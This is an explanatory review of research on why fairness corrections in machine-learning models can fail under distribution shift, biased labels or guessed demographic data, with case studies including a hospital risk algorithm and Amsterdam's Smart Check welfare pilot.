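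The gaps between groups changed over the decade, both in the original models and in the versions the researchers updated. An automatic check triggered an update whenever predicted risks no longer matched outcomes across all patients, which happened twice for the death model, six times for readmission and four times for pneumonia. Some updates restored fairness and others widened the gaps. The check did not test groups separately, so nothing in the procedure prevented gaps between them. A developer who corrects a model before launch and later updates it this way could therefore undo the correction without noticing. The estimates by sex are less certain than those by race, because women had only about 9% of the operations.

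### Corrected models in other hospitals

In the largest test of whether fairness carries over between hospitals, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston (*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*). Each model was trained to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or the absence of any finding. The researchers combined these four tasks with four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. They measured the gap between groups in how often the models missed a disease or called a sick patient healthy, the error most likely to delay treatment.

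The corrections worked on new images from the same collection. For enlarged hearts, ordinary models had a 20-point gap in the rate of missed cases between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Two of the corrections could close this gap with little loss of overall performance. But when the task was to recognize healthy patients, the models with the smallest gaps predicted risks that matched actual outcomes less evenly across groups.

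Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that performed well in Boston also tended to perform well elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, the correlation was negative, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more it was positive but weak, below 0.5. In the remaining eight it was stronger, reaching 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age. A small gap in Boston was therefore a useful sign of a small gap elsewhere in about half the combinations, but a hospital with only its own data would not know which ones.

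The researchers also looked for a better way to choose a model using data from only one hospital. They measured how easily a simple classifier could guess a patient's group from each model's learned features. Choosing the model whose features revealed the least about the group led to smaller gaps in outside data, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. This average covers 42 combinations of task, grouping and outside dataset. The best training method on average was DANN, which penalizes a model if a second model can guess the group from its features.

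A likely reason is that such models rely less on demographic shortcuts, such as treating signs of old age as signs of disease, which may stop working in a different population. But sex directly causes some differences in disease, as with breast cancer, and a model that ignores it may serve patients worse in those cases. A better average also does not guarantee a small gap at any particular hospital.

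Moving a model to a new setting can create a gap by harming one group more than another. One uncorrected model from Stanford wrongly called sick patients healthy at almost the same rate for women and men. On the Boston images, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points after rounding.

A correction can fail when a model moves to another unit of the same hospital. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 17,641 patients from general intensive care units to predict who would stay longer than three days, then set thresholds to equalize error rates across age groups. In the general units, the equalized odds gap fell almost to zero, and the accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8. Among 10,442 patients in the same hospital's cardiac units, the correction increased the equalized odds gap from 5 points to 16, and the accuracy gap reached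 11.4 points. The uncorrected model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for other ages in the general units, but more accurate for them in the cardiac units, so a correction fitted to the general units was unlikely to work in the cardiac units.

To find out what had changed, the researchers drew a diagram of which variables cause which. For each variable, they reweighted the two sets of patients so that its causes matched, then tested whether the variable still differed. Age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments all still differed. They also studied a model for skin conditions, which had an accuracy gap between age groups of 1 point in the United States and 13 points in Colombia. The patients' ages, the frequency of some conditions and the images all differed between the two countries. This kind of test can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out, because it may miss real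 differences when samples are small.

Retraining on local data helps, but it does not necessarily remove gaps between patient groups. Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, moved an uncorrected model of prolonged opioid use after surgery from Stanford to the US veterans' health system. The base rate rose from 14.7% to 34.3%. The model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a patient with the outcome above one without it, fell from 0.74 to 0.70. Small gaps in AUROC also appeared between groups, such as 0.68 for Hispanic patients and 0.70 for others. Some of these gaps may have existed at Stanford but been hard to detect in its test set of 8,301 patients, compared with 397,150 in the veterans' data. Retraining raised the overall AUROC to 0.82, but a difference remained between patients who had taken opioids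 before surgery and those who had not.

Because of results like these, *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a review of medical studies, gives more weight to tests at other institutions than to tests on a developer's own data.

### What the mathematical guarantees assume

A developer who can limit how far conditions will change can calculate a worst case in advance. For label shift and two groups, A and B, Chen and colleagues prove that

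demographic parity gap in use ≤ gap in testing + m(A) × |TPR(A) − FPR(A)| + m(B) × |TPR(B) − FPR(B)|,

where m is the most that a group's base rate can move, and TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. The welfare office in the earlier example had a gap of 7 points, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. If each base rate can move by up to 5 points, the gap can reach 7 + 3.5 + 3.5 = 14 points. It does so if group A's base rate rises from 20% to 25% while group B's falls from 10% to 5%. If both rise by 5 points, the gap stays at 7.

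The formula also shows that the better a model separates faulty claims from sound ones, the more its flag rates change with the base rates.

For covariate shift, each group adds √(s × (1 − s) × V) to the worst case, where s is the group's selection rate and V measures how unevenly the mix of people has changed. Suppose a lender approves everyone in a group who has a steady job, which is half of the group. In a new town, 60% of the group have steady jobs. People with steady jobs are now 1.2 times as common as before and the others 0.8 times as common, so V, the variance of these two ratios, is 0.04. The formula gives √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04) = 0.1, or 10 points, which equals the rise in the approval rate from 50% to 60%. The term is largest when the selection rate is 50%, so the same change adds less to the worst case for a lender that approves nearly everyone.

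These guarantees hold only if there is a reliable limit on the size of the shift and the shift is purely of one kind. Chen and colleagues checked them on 1.6 million census records. Differences between states looked mostly like covariate shift, and changes from 2014 to 2018 mostly like label shift. The label-shift bound worked reasonably well over time, overestimating the real change in the gap but giving the right order of magnitude. Between states, the bound on demographic parity was useful only for some choices of threshold. For compound shifts, adding the two bounds doesn't work without information about the stages in between, so there is no simple guarantee for cases like the intensive care units.

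### Methods designed to survive a shift

Some methods try to prevent the problem by using only features whose relationships stay stable. Schrouff and colleagues found that this would leave their intensive care model with no usable features. Other methods adapt the model to each new site, but many need recorded outcomes from that site and produce a separate model for each one.

*Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023) instead presents a way to make a model robust before anyone knows where it will be used. The method is based on the fact that the demographic parity gap in use cannot exceed the gap in testing plus the change in each group's average prediction. During training, it looks for small changes to the model's weights that would move each group's average prediction the most, and penalizes the model for that movement. These changes stand in for an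 unknown shift, and the developer has to choose how large they may be.

In a test on the Adult dataset with an artificial shift, an uncorrected model had a gap of 15.1 points. The new method reduced it to 0.4 points, compared with 0.8 for the best competing method, at about the same accuracy. Another method designed for shifts left a gap of 10 points. On newer census data, the new method's advantage was harder to justify. Its gap was 0.5 points smaller than that of an ordinary fairness penalty (1.8 versus 2.3), but its accuracy was 3.6 points lower (74.2% versus 77.8%).

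*Face4FairShifts* (2025) provides 100,000 face images from four visual domains, so developers can train a method on some domains and test it on another.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) presents a more recent method that protects against changes in group sizes. In its example, a model selects 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group grows from none of the population to all of it, the gap between the groups stays at 40 points, but the overall selection rate falls from 80% to 40%. Such a change matters to a lender with a fixed budget or a clinic with limited beds. The method trains 30 models on data reweighted to represent different group sizes, then mixes them to keep the gap small and the overall rate near a target.

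Taturyan and colleagues trained the method on California's census data and tested it in 11 other states. In every state, the method stayed closer to the target rate than the other methods did. Two standard corrections selected fewer people than intended in states with a high proportion of White residents. The method's rate still varied somewhat because the states differed in more than their racial composition. It also lost more accuracy than the other methods on the Adult dataset when the researchers required a very small demographic parity gap.

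## What if the outcome labels or the group data are wrong?

If the records are wrong, a correction can appear to meet its fairness target while the system still treats groups unequally. In a test on job applications, a correction that seemed to have removed age discrimination left a gap of nearly 10 percentage points against older applicants. Mistakes about people's race or sex can cause similar problems, and in some tests they made a corrected ranking less fair than the original.

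### A hiring model that only looked fair

Label bias is systematic error in the recorded outcomes used to train or evaluate a model. A hiring model, for example, usually learns to predict which applicants employers called back, and some employers discriminate. Researchers can't tell from ordinary hiring records how much discrimination affected the callbacks. If younger applicants received more callbacks, employers may have favored them for their age, or the younger applicants may have been better qualified.

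An audit study can separate these explanations. Researchers send employers matched applications that differ in a protected attribute and compare the responses. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an earlier audit study, in which economists sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The applicants had comparable skills and experience but were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. The callback rate was 18% lower for the middle group and 35% lower for the oldest group than for the youngest. Sariola and colleagues merged the two older groups and compared them with the younger applicants. The callback rate was 19% for younger applicants and 14% for older ones.

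They then trained models to predict callbacks, as a firm might do to automate its screening. To correct the models, they used resampling, a common pre-processing method. They randomly deleted older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. Each model recommended the highest-scoring 16% of applicants, the same share that received callbacks overall.

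Their main measure was the gap in false positive rates, here the share of applicants labeled "no callback" whom the model recommended anyway. A positive gap means that the model favored younger applicants. The results for one type of model, a random forest, were:

| Training labels | Test labels | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 points |
| Resampled | Original | −3.1 points |
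| Resampled | Repaired | 4.2 points |
| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 points |

The resampled model seemed to favor older applicants slightly when judged by the employers' own decisions. After the researchers repaired the test labels to remove the estimated discrimination, the same model favored younger applicants. The gap on repaired labels was 9.5 points for a neural network, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of about 10. The comparison doesn't include an uncorrected model on repaired labels, so it doesn't show whether resampling helped.

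A made-up example from the paper shows how biased labels can hide much of a gap in false positive rates. Employers did not call back 100 younger and 100 older applicants, and a model recommends 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones. The false positive rates are 30% and 20%, a gap of 10 points. Suppose another 20 younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and the model recommended 15 of them. With corrected labels, the younger group's rate is 45 out of 120, or 37.5%. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 older applicants missed out only because of their age, and the model recommended 15 of them. Those 15 recommendations were right, so the older group's rate is 5 out of 80, or about 6%. With the same recommendations, the gap is now about 31 points.

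### Repairing the labels

To repair the labels, Sariola and colleagues estimated how much being younger raised each applicant's chance of a callback:

1. They trained a random forest to predict callbacks from the résumé and the age group.
2. For each applicant, they predicted the chance of a callback twice, once as a younger person and once as an older person, with everything else the same. The difference is the estimated treatment effect of age, τ(x) = P(callback | x, younger) − P(callback | x, older), where x is the rest of the résumé.
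3. They changed labels in pairs. A younger applicant lost a callback, starting with those for whom age seemed to matter most, and an older applicant gained one.
4. They stopped when both age groups had the same callback rate.

For older applicants, the printed algorithm starts with the smallest estimated effects. This is puzzling because the stated aim, to change the decisions that age most likely determined, implies starting with the largest.

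Training on repaired labels reduced the random forest's gap by 60% compared with resampling, but lowered AUROC by about one point. When the researchers doubled the discrimination in the data, the resampled model's gap was −3.8 points on the original labels and 13.3 points on the repaired ones. Training on repaired labels kept the gap to 4.9 points.

These results probably overstate how well the repair method works, because the researchers also used it to produce the test labels. Nobody knows which applicants employers turned down because of age. The models were also weak, with an uncorrected AUROC of 0.58 or 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Such models can look fair without being useful. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight AI platforms on résumés and found that several seemed relatively unbiased but could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

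The repair method also needs data that few employers have. Equal callback rates are the right target here only because the economists made the résumés comparable. To imitate ordinary hiring data, Sariola and colleagues removed résumés until 90% of the younger applicants and 10% of the older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that made callbacks more likely. The resampled neural network seemed to favor older applicants by 11 points on the original labels, but it favored younger applicants by 27 points on repaired labels. Even training on repaired labels left some bias toward younger applicants in this extreme case.

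### Predicting cost instead of illness

Records can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programs that offer extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its program if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

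The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs, which the health systems treated as a sign of medical need. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick White patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than White patients (1.90 versus 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 versus $7,540 a year). Black patients also had more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits.

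Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A standard correction could easily have failed to fix this problem. The algorithm predicted costs well, so a developer who compared predicted costs with actual costs might have found little to fix. Equalized odds would only have balanced the errors in predicting high costs between Black and White patients. Separate thresholds for the two groups could have brought more Black patients into the program, but within each group, patients with high costs would still have come ahead of patients with more illnesses.

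The researchers changed the prediction target instead. They took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of cost and health, with health measured by the number of active chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 84% according to HealthExec, a trade publication, and by 86% according to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked. Neither figure measures the retrained algorithm's effect on patients in live use.

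It is unclear whether the manufacturer, UnitedHealth Group's Optum business, put the new target into its product, Impact Pro. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it, Government Technology reported. UnitedHealth replied that the model was highly predictive of cost and that the score was only one of many pieces of information for doctors to consider. It is also unclear how the inquiry ended. Optum now markets another product, Value Connect, that uses AI to identify patients who need support. Its inputs include how much care patients use, but whether it has the same fault depends mostly on the outcome it predicts.

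Choosing a better target will not remove every injustice from the data. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of disabled borrowers who struggle to repay loans because employers discriminate against them. The repayment records are accurate, and a lender could use them to satisfy equal opportunity, but that fairness measure does not account for the discrimination that made repayment harder.

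### The right correction depends on the fault

Developers rarely know exactly what is wrong with their data. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, therefore started with student records in which women and men passed at similar rates. They treated those records as fair and introduced one fault at a time, with men as the disadvantaged group:

- **Label bias.** They lowered men's scores, so that some men who had passed appeared to have failed.
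- **Self-selection.** They removed some of the men, especially those with low scores. This can happen in real data when only the strongest members of a group apply.
- **Malicious selection.** They removed men who had passed and women who had failed, making men look worse than they were.

They trained models on the faulty records, applied eight corrections, and tested the results on the original records. The table omits one correction, a variant of relabeling for equal opportunity, which gave similar results to that method.

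| Correction | Label bias | Self-selection | Malicious selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Mostly helped | Helped | Helped |
| Changing training labels to equalize pass rates | Mostly helped | Harmed | Harmed |
| Removing sex from the data | Usually helped | Helped | Helped |
| Changing uncertain predictions to achieve demographic parity | Best at moderate and high levels | Harmed | Harmed |
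| Changing uncertain predictions to achieve equal opportunity | Gaps shrank or held steady | Harmed | Mixed |
| Equalized odds post-processing | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Post-processing for calibration and approximately equal error rates | No help or some harm | No help or some harm | Harmed |

The three methods that change labels or uncertain predictions can only turn fails into passes for men and passes into fails for women. This can undo label bias against men. But after self-selection, the men left in the data are the stronger students, so the data already overstate how well men do, and these methods make the error worse. Reweighing doesn't change the labels, which is closer to reversing a distorted selection.

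An ordinary test on faulty labels could have led a developer to choose the wrong method. In one dataset with label bias, two of the methods that change uncertain predictions performed best on the original labels but scored poorly on the faulty ones. Three other methods scored well on the faulty labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the original ones. Label bias distorted the measurements of accuracy and equalized odds, but not of the demographic parity gap, which depends only on the model's decisions. Selection bias distorted all five measures that Legast and colleagues used.

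On the original records, several corrections improved both fairness and accuracy. When corrections seem to reduce accuracy on standard benchmarks, part of that loss may therefore occur because their predictions differ from biased labels.

These results can help match methods to faults, but they don't rank the methods for general use. The experiment used only education data, tested one fault at a time, and included no in-processing methods. Women and men had nearly equal pass rates in the original records, which favors methods that equalize pass rates. It also favors removing the sex variable, which is often a weak remedy elsewhere.

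### Outcomes known only for selected people

Selective labels are outcomes that an organization knows only for the people it selected. A lender learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. The records can therefore mislead even if every recorded outcome is correct.

In an invented example, 700 people in each of two groups would repay a loan. The lender previously approved 540 of them in group A but only 280 in group B. It now has a new model, corrected for equal opportunity using the known outcomes.

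| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would repay | 700 | 700 |
| Approved in the past, so the lender knows they repay | 540 | 280 |
| Approved by the new model | 486 (90%) | 252 (90%) |
| Refused in the past, so the lender does not know | 160 | 420 |
| Approved by the new model | 80 (50%) | 210 (50%) |
| All repayers approved by the new model | 566 (81%) | 462 (66%) |

In the lender's records, the model approves 90% of known repayers in both groups. Among everyone who would repay, it approves 81% of group A and 66% of group B, a gap of 15 points. The gap arises because the model is less likely to approve people the lender refused before, who look riskier on paper, and group B has more of them. The lender cannot find this gap in its own records, however many it has. It would need new information, for example from lending to a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse.

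### Guessing people's race or sex

A developer also needs to know which group each person belongs to, at least for testing. Laws and social norms often prevent employers and lenders from collecting this information, so some estimate it. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) reports that US lenders and health insurers use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates race from a person's surname and address. Meta has also used estimated race to correct how it delivers advertisements.

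The method starts with the racial makeup of people who share a surname and updates it using where the person lives:

P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race).

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are White, and a Black person is four times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's neighborhood. If surnames and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race, the odds that the applicant is Black are 0.5 × 4 to 0.5 × 1, or 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance. If the lender labels everyone like this applicant as Black, it will mislabel one in five of them.

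Random errors in the group data make a gap look smaller and weaken the correction. For example, a lender with equal numbers of Black and White applicants might approve 60% of the White applicants and 40% of the Black ones, but mislabel a random fifth of each group as the other. Its records would show approval rates of 56% and 44%, so the real gap of 20 points would look like 12. Suppose the lender then adjusts its thresholds to close the apparent gap, which lowers approval rates by 6 points for everyone labeled White and raises them by 6 points for everyone labeled Black. Both recorded rates become 50%, but the true rates are 56.4% and 43.6%, a gap of almost 13 points. The approval rate for Black applicants mislabeled as White falls from 40% to 34%.

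Ghosh and colleagues tested what happens when a ranking method relies on guesses like these. The method, which LinkedIn developed and deployed, reorders a list so that each group's share near the top matches its share of the population. In simulations, the rankings became less fair as the guesses became less accurate. With enough errors, some were less fair than the uncorrected list.

The researchers also reordered real rankings of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrian athletes. In three versions they used guesses of race and sex based on names, and in a fourth they used guesses based on photographs. They compared the results with those from using the people's stated sex and their race as perceived by online workers.

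The chess rankings were much less fair when players' demographic groups were guessed, and one version that guessed from names did worse than the original ranking. It labeled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as White, so the correction moved the wrong people and left Hispanic men less represented near the top than before. Some versions also mistook high-scoring men for women, which made the ranking seem to need less adjustment, so the actual women gained less.

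Overall averages hid some of these problems. The corrected equestrian rankings were fairly close to those based on accurate group data, but Asian men remained underrepresented in all but one version, which had correctly identified six of the seven Asian men. In the founder rankings, one version mislabeled three high-scoring Black men, and the correction moved two low-scoring Black men to very high positions to compensate. A standard measure of ranking quality barely changed, so a company that monitored only quality would probably not have noticed.

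Ghosh and colleagues advise against using guessed group data in fair ranking unless the guesses are extremely accurate. They did not test the surname-and-address method, and newer tools may make fewer errors than the ones they used in 2021. Still, a few mistakes can greatly affect a small group. A correction could account for the uncertainty in the guesses, but it would make rankings fair only on average over many lists, which is little help to people left off a particular hiring shortlist.

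Asking people for the information avoids these guesses, but the organization has to decide what to ask. A person's own description may be best for some purposes, but Airbnb uses perceived race to detect discrimination by its hosts, since hosts react to what they see. The categories can also be too broad. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review of AI recruitment, describes an audit of a public employment system in which overall parity between women and men could hide disparities by age and salary level.

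## What happened when public services and a health system corrected their models?

Amsterdam corrected a welfare model that wrongly flagged too many foreign nationals. The correction worked in testing, but in live use the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreign nationals, and the city ended the project. Corrections for several other public services look more successful, although researchers tested them only on past records. UC Davis Health, a Californian health system, found that its model understated the needs of some groups and responded mainly by changing how staff contacted patients.

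### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to official figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

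In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworkers' first check. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a higher share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable residents out of debt, because people who are overpaid welfare have to pay it back. The city expected to spare up to 125 people debt collection and to save €2.4 million a year.

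Smart Check used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that could stand in for them. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff trace a prediction back to particular features. The model gave each application a risk score and flagged any that scored above 0.56.

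Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical analysis by Lighthouse Reports journalists who examined the system. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had applied it too readily to foreign nationals, the model could learn to do the same.

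### The correction passes its first test

The city chose to equalize the false positive share, the share of each group that is wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so every group should bear the same burden. It decided against the false discovery rate, which it thought had more to do with the model's efficiency than with its effect on vulnerable groups. The choice mattered, as the first model's results show:

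| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the false discovery rate.

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organizations rarely do before launching a model. The caseworkers instead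 wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The city then reweighted the training data to weaken the link between nationality and the label, the same idea as in Kamiran and Calders's method. Among past cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the opposite among cases that did not. The city did not try to correct other gaps.

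On the pre-pilot applications, the corrected model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western nationals. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city said in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the government's online Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

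The correction also substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened too. The journalists found the problem affecting parents. The city said its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

### The gap reverses in the live pilot

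The live pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, although the city says it began in April. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreign nationals. In the first model, both gaps were in the opposite direction. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

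A wrong flag did not always lead to a full investigation. According to the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided whether to grant the benefit. The pilot affected real applicants. The city measured how often the model wrongly flagged them, but the published results do not show how long those people waited for their money or what else happened to them.

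### Why did the gap reverse?

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations. The model was trained on data in which more than half of the cases deserved investigation, so it probably gave ordinary applicants scores that were too high. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. But a threshold that is too low for everyone does not explain why the model went from wrongly flagging too many foreign nationals to wrongly flagging too many Dutch nationals.

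A general fall in base rates does not easily explain the reversal either. The figures in the table above imply that 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants deserved investigation. If both base rates had fallen to a similar low level with error rates unchanged, the gap would have reopened against non-Dutch applicants, but the pilot showed the opposite.

Error rates more likely changed within the groups. The training data came from people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious, while the pilot covered all incoming applications. A feature that separated good from bad applications among suspicious Dutch applicants may have worked less well among Dutch applicants in general. The people judging the flags may also have changed their standards, because reviews had consequences only during the pilot. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

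Chance is another possible explanation, at least for the gap between women and men. Lighthouse Reports released counts of correct and incorrect flags for eight demographic groupings with its code, but the text of its analysis gives the gender gap only as a percentage, with no margin of error. As a rough example, if the pilot included 800 women and 800 men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 wrongly flagged men. If the model treated both sexes alike, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in six. With the same group sizes, a 22% gap would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the model wrongly flagged at least about 18% of the men. Caseworkers had flagged about 7% of people in total, so a share that high would mean a very large increase in flags.

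The nationality gap is harder to judge because Lighthouse Reports calls the difference in false positive shares substantial without giving a figure in the text. A significance test on the released counts could show whether chance plausibly explains either gap. If it does, the pilot's 1,600 applications were too few to tell whether the city had made the model fair.

The data have other weaknesses. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote the tests and city officials ran them, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. When the officials reran parts of the analysis, they could not reproduce the original split between training and test data. The results for the corrected model also differed slightly from those in the city's bias report, though not enough to change the conclusions.

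### What was lost without a comparison group

Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the model with the caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center instead says a human reviewed the same applications at the start of the pilot, but it gives no results from those reviews by sex or nationality.

The comparison matters because the caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. If their gap between women and men in the summer of 2023 was 10%, the model made things worse for women, but if it was 40%, the model made things better. The city could have measured this gap by sending a random share of the applications through the old process. The same test would also have shown whether the old process became less accurate that summer, which would have suggested that the applicants had changed,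 not that the model was faulty.

### The city and its critics draw different conclusions

The city's account of the pilot is more favorable than the journalists'. Its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that in the final evaluation the model produced fewer false positives than the old method and apparently performed better, but that the evaluators could not determine whether it discriminated. The journalists found more investigations and too many wrong flags. Neither side explains the disagreement. Part of it could be that they counted different things, since an employee checked every flag before an investigation began.

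According to both accounts, the project ended because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it in November 2023. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to test and refine the model. The city council accepted the alderman's decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

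Some critics had opposed the project from the start. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, called on the city to end it. The council argued that analyzing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age and some other features but went ahead. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned before the pilot that a correction for nationality might leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, worse off without anyone noticing. He later recommended stopping because the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

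Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, was uneasy about the decision to end the pilot for a different reason. The city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found biased. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. A better correction would not have settled the wider dispute over whether cities should use such models at all.

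### Group-specific thresholds on four policy problems

Other public-sector evidence is more encouraging. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) compared corrections on four problems. Three came from the researchers' earlier work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data.

| Problem | What the model looks for | Number selected | Groups compared by |
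|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | People likely to be back in jail within a year | 500 | Race |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Properties likely to have a violation within a year | 500 | Median income |
| School support in El Salvador | Students likely to drop out | 10,000 | Age relative to school grade |
| School crowdfunding on the US site DonorsChoose | Projects likely to miss their funding goal | 1,000 | Poverty level |

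In all four, selection is meant to bring help or protection, and there is not enough for everyone who needs it. The researchers therefore compared true positive rates, the share of people in need whom the model selects. Models built only for accuracy had disparities of 30% to 100%. A 100% disparity means that a person in need from one group was twice as likely to be selected as a person in need from the other.

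The best correction was a version of group-specific thresholds. It ranks the people in each group by risk and selects from the top of each list so that the true positive rates are equal and all the places are filled. With 100 places, for example, this might give 75 to Black people and 25 to White people. In the next period, the agency selects the 75 Black people and 25 White people with the highest new scores. It keeps these numbers rather than the cutoff scores because scores tend to drift over time and the number of places is fixed.

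The researchers trained their models on earlier records, chose the split on a later period and tested it on a period after that. This is a harder test than dividing records at random, as benchmark studies commonly do, because the split had to work on later outcomes. The thresholds reduced the disparities in all four problems and removed them in most cases, with almost no loss of accuracy. Lamba and colleagues think accuracy barely fell because places were limited. When far more people need help than an agency can reach, many different sets of 500 people are about equally accurate choices, and some have smaller disparities between groups.

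Other methods were less reliable:

- **Removing the protected attribute** helped somewhat in El Salvador and on DonorsChoose, had no effect in San Jose, and made the gap slightly worse in Johnson County.
- **Resampling the training data** in six different ways sometimes helped in El Salvador and on DonorsChoose, but never produced fair results in the other two problems.
- **An in-processing method** reduced the gap slightly in three problems and widened it in El Salvador. It equalizes errors around the model's normal threshold, which is not where an agency with 500 places has to draw the line.
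- **Choosing the fairest of many ordinary models** could remove the gap on DonorsChoose, but only by giving up nearly half of the model's precision, the share of selected projects that really needed help.
- **Training a separate model for each group** worked about as well as thresholds in three problems. In San Jose, which had only 4,593 properties, it overshot and reversed the gap.

Resampling is the closest of these methods to Amsterdam's, since both change how much particular training records influence the model. Its mixed results suggest that Amsterdam's trouble may not have been unusual. A developer who changes the training data cannot be sure how the model's selections will change, whereas thresholds change the selections directly. Fixing the number of people selected would also have prevented the increase in investigations. But thresholds would have required Amsterdam to use each applicant's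 nationality when making decisions, which raises legal problems, and its aim was to avoid wrongly investigating people rather than to share out help.

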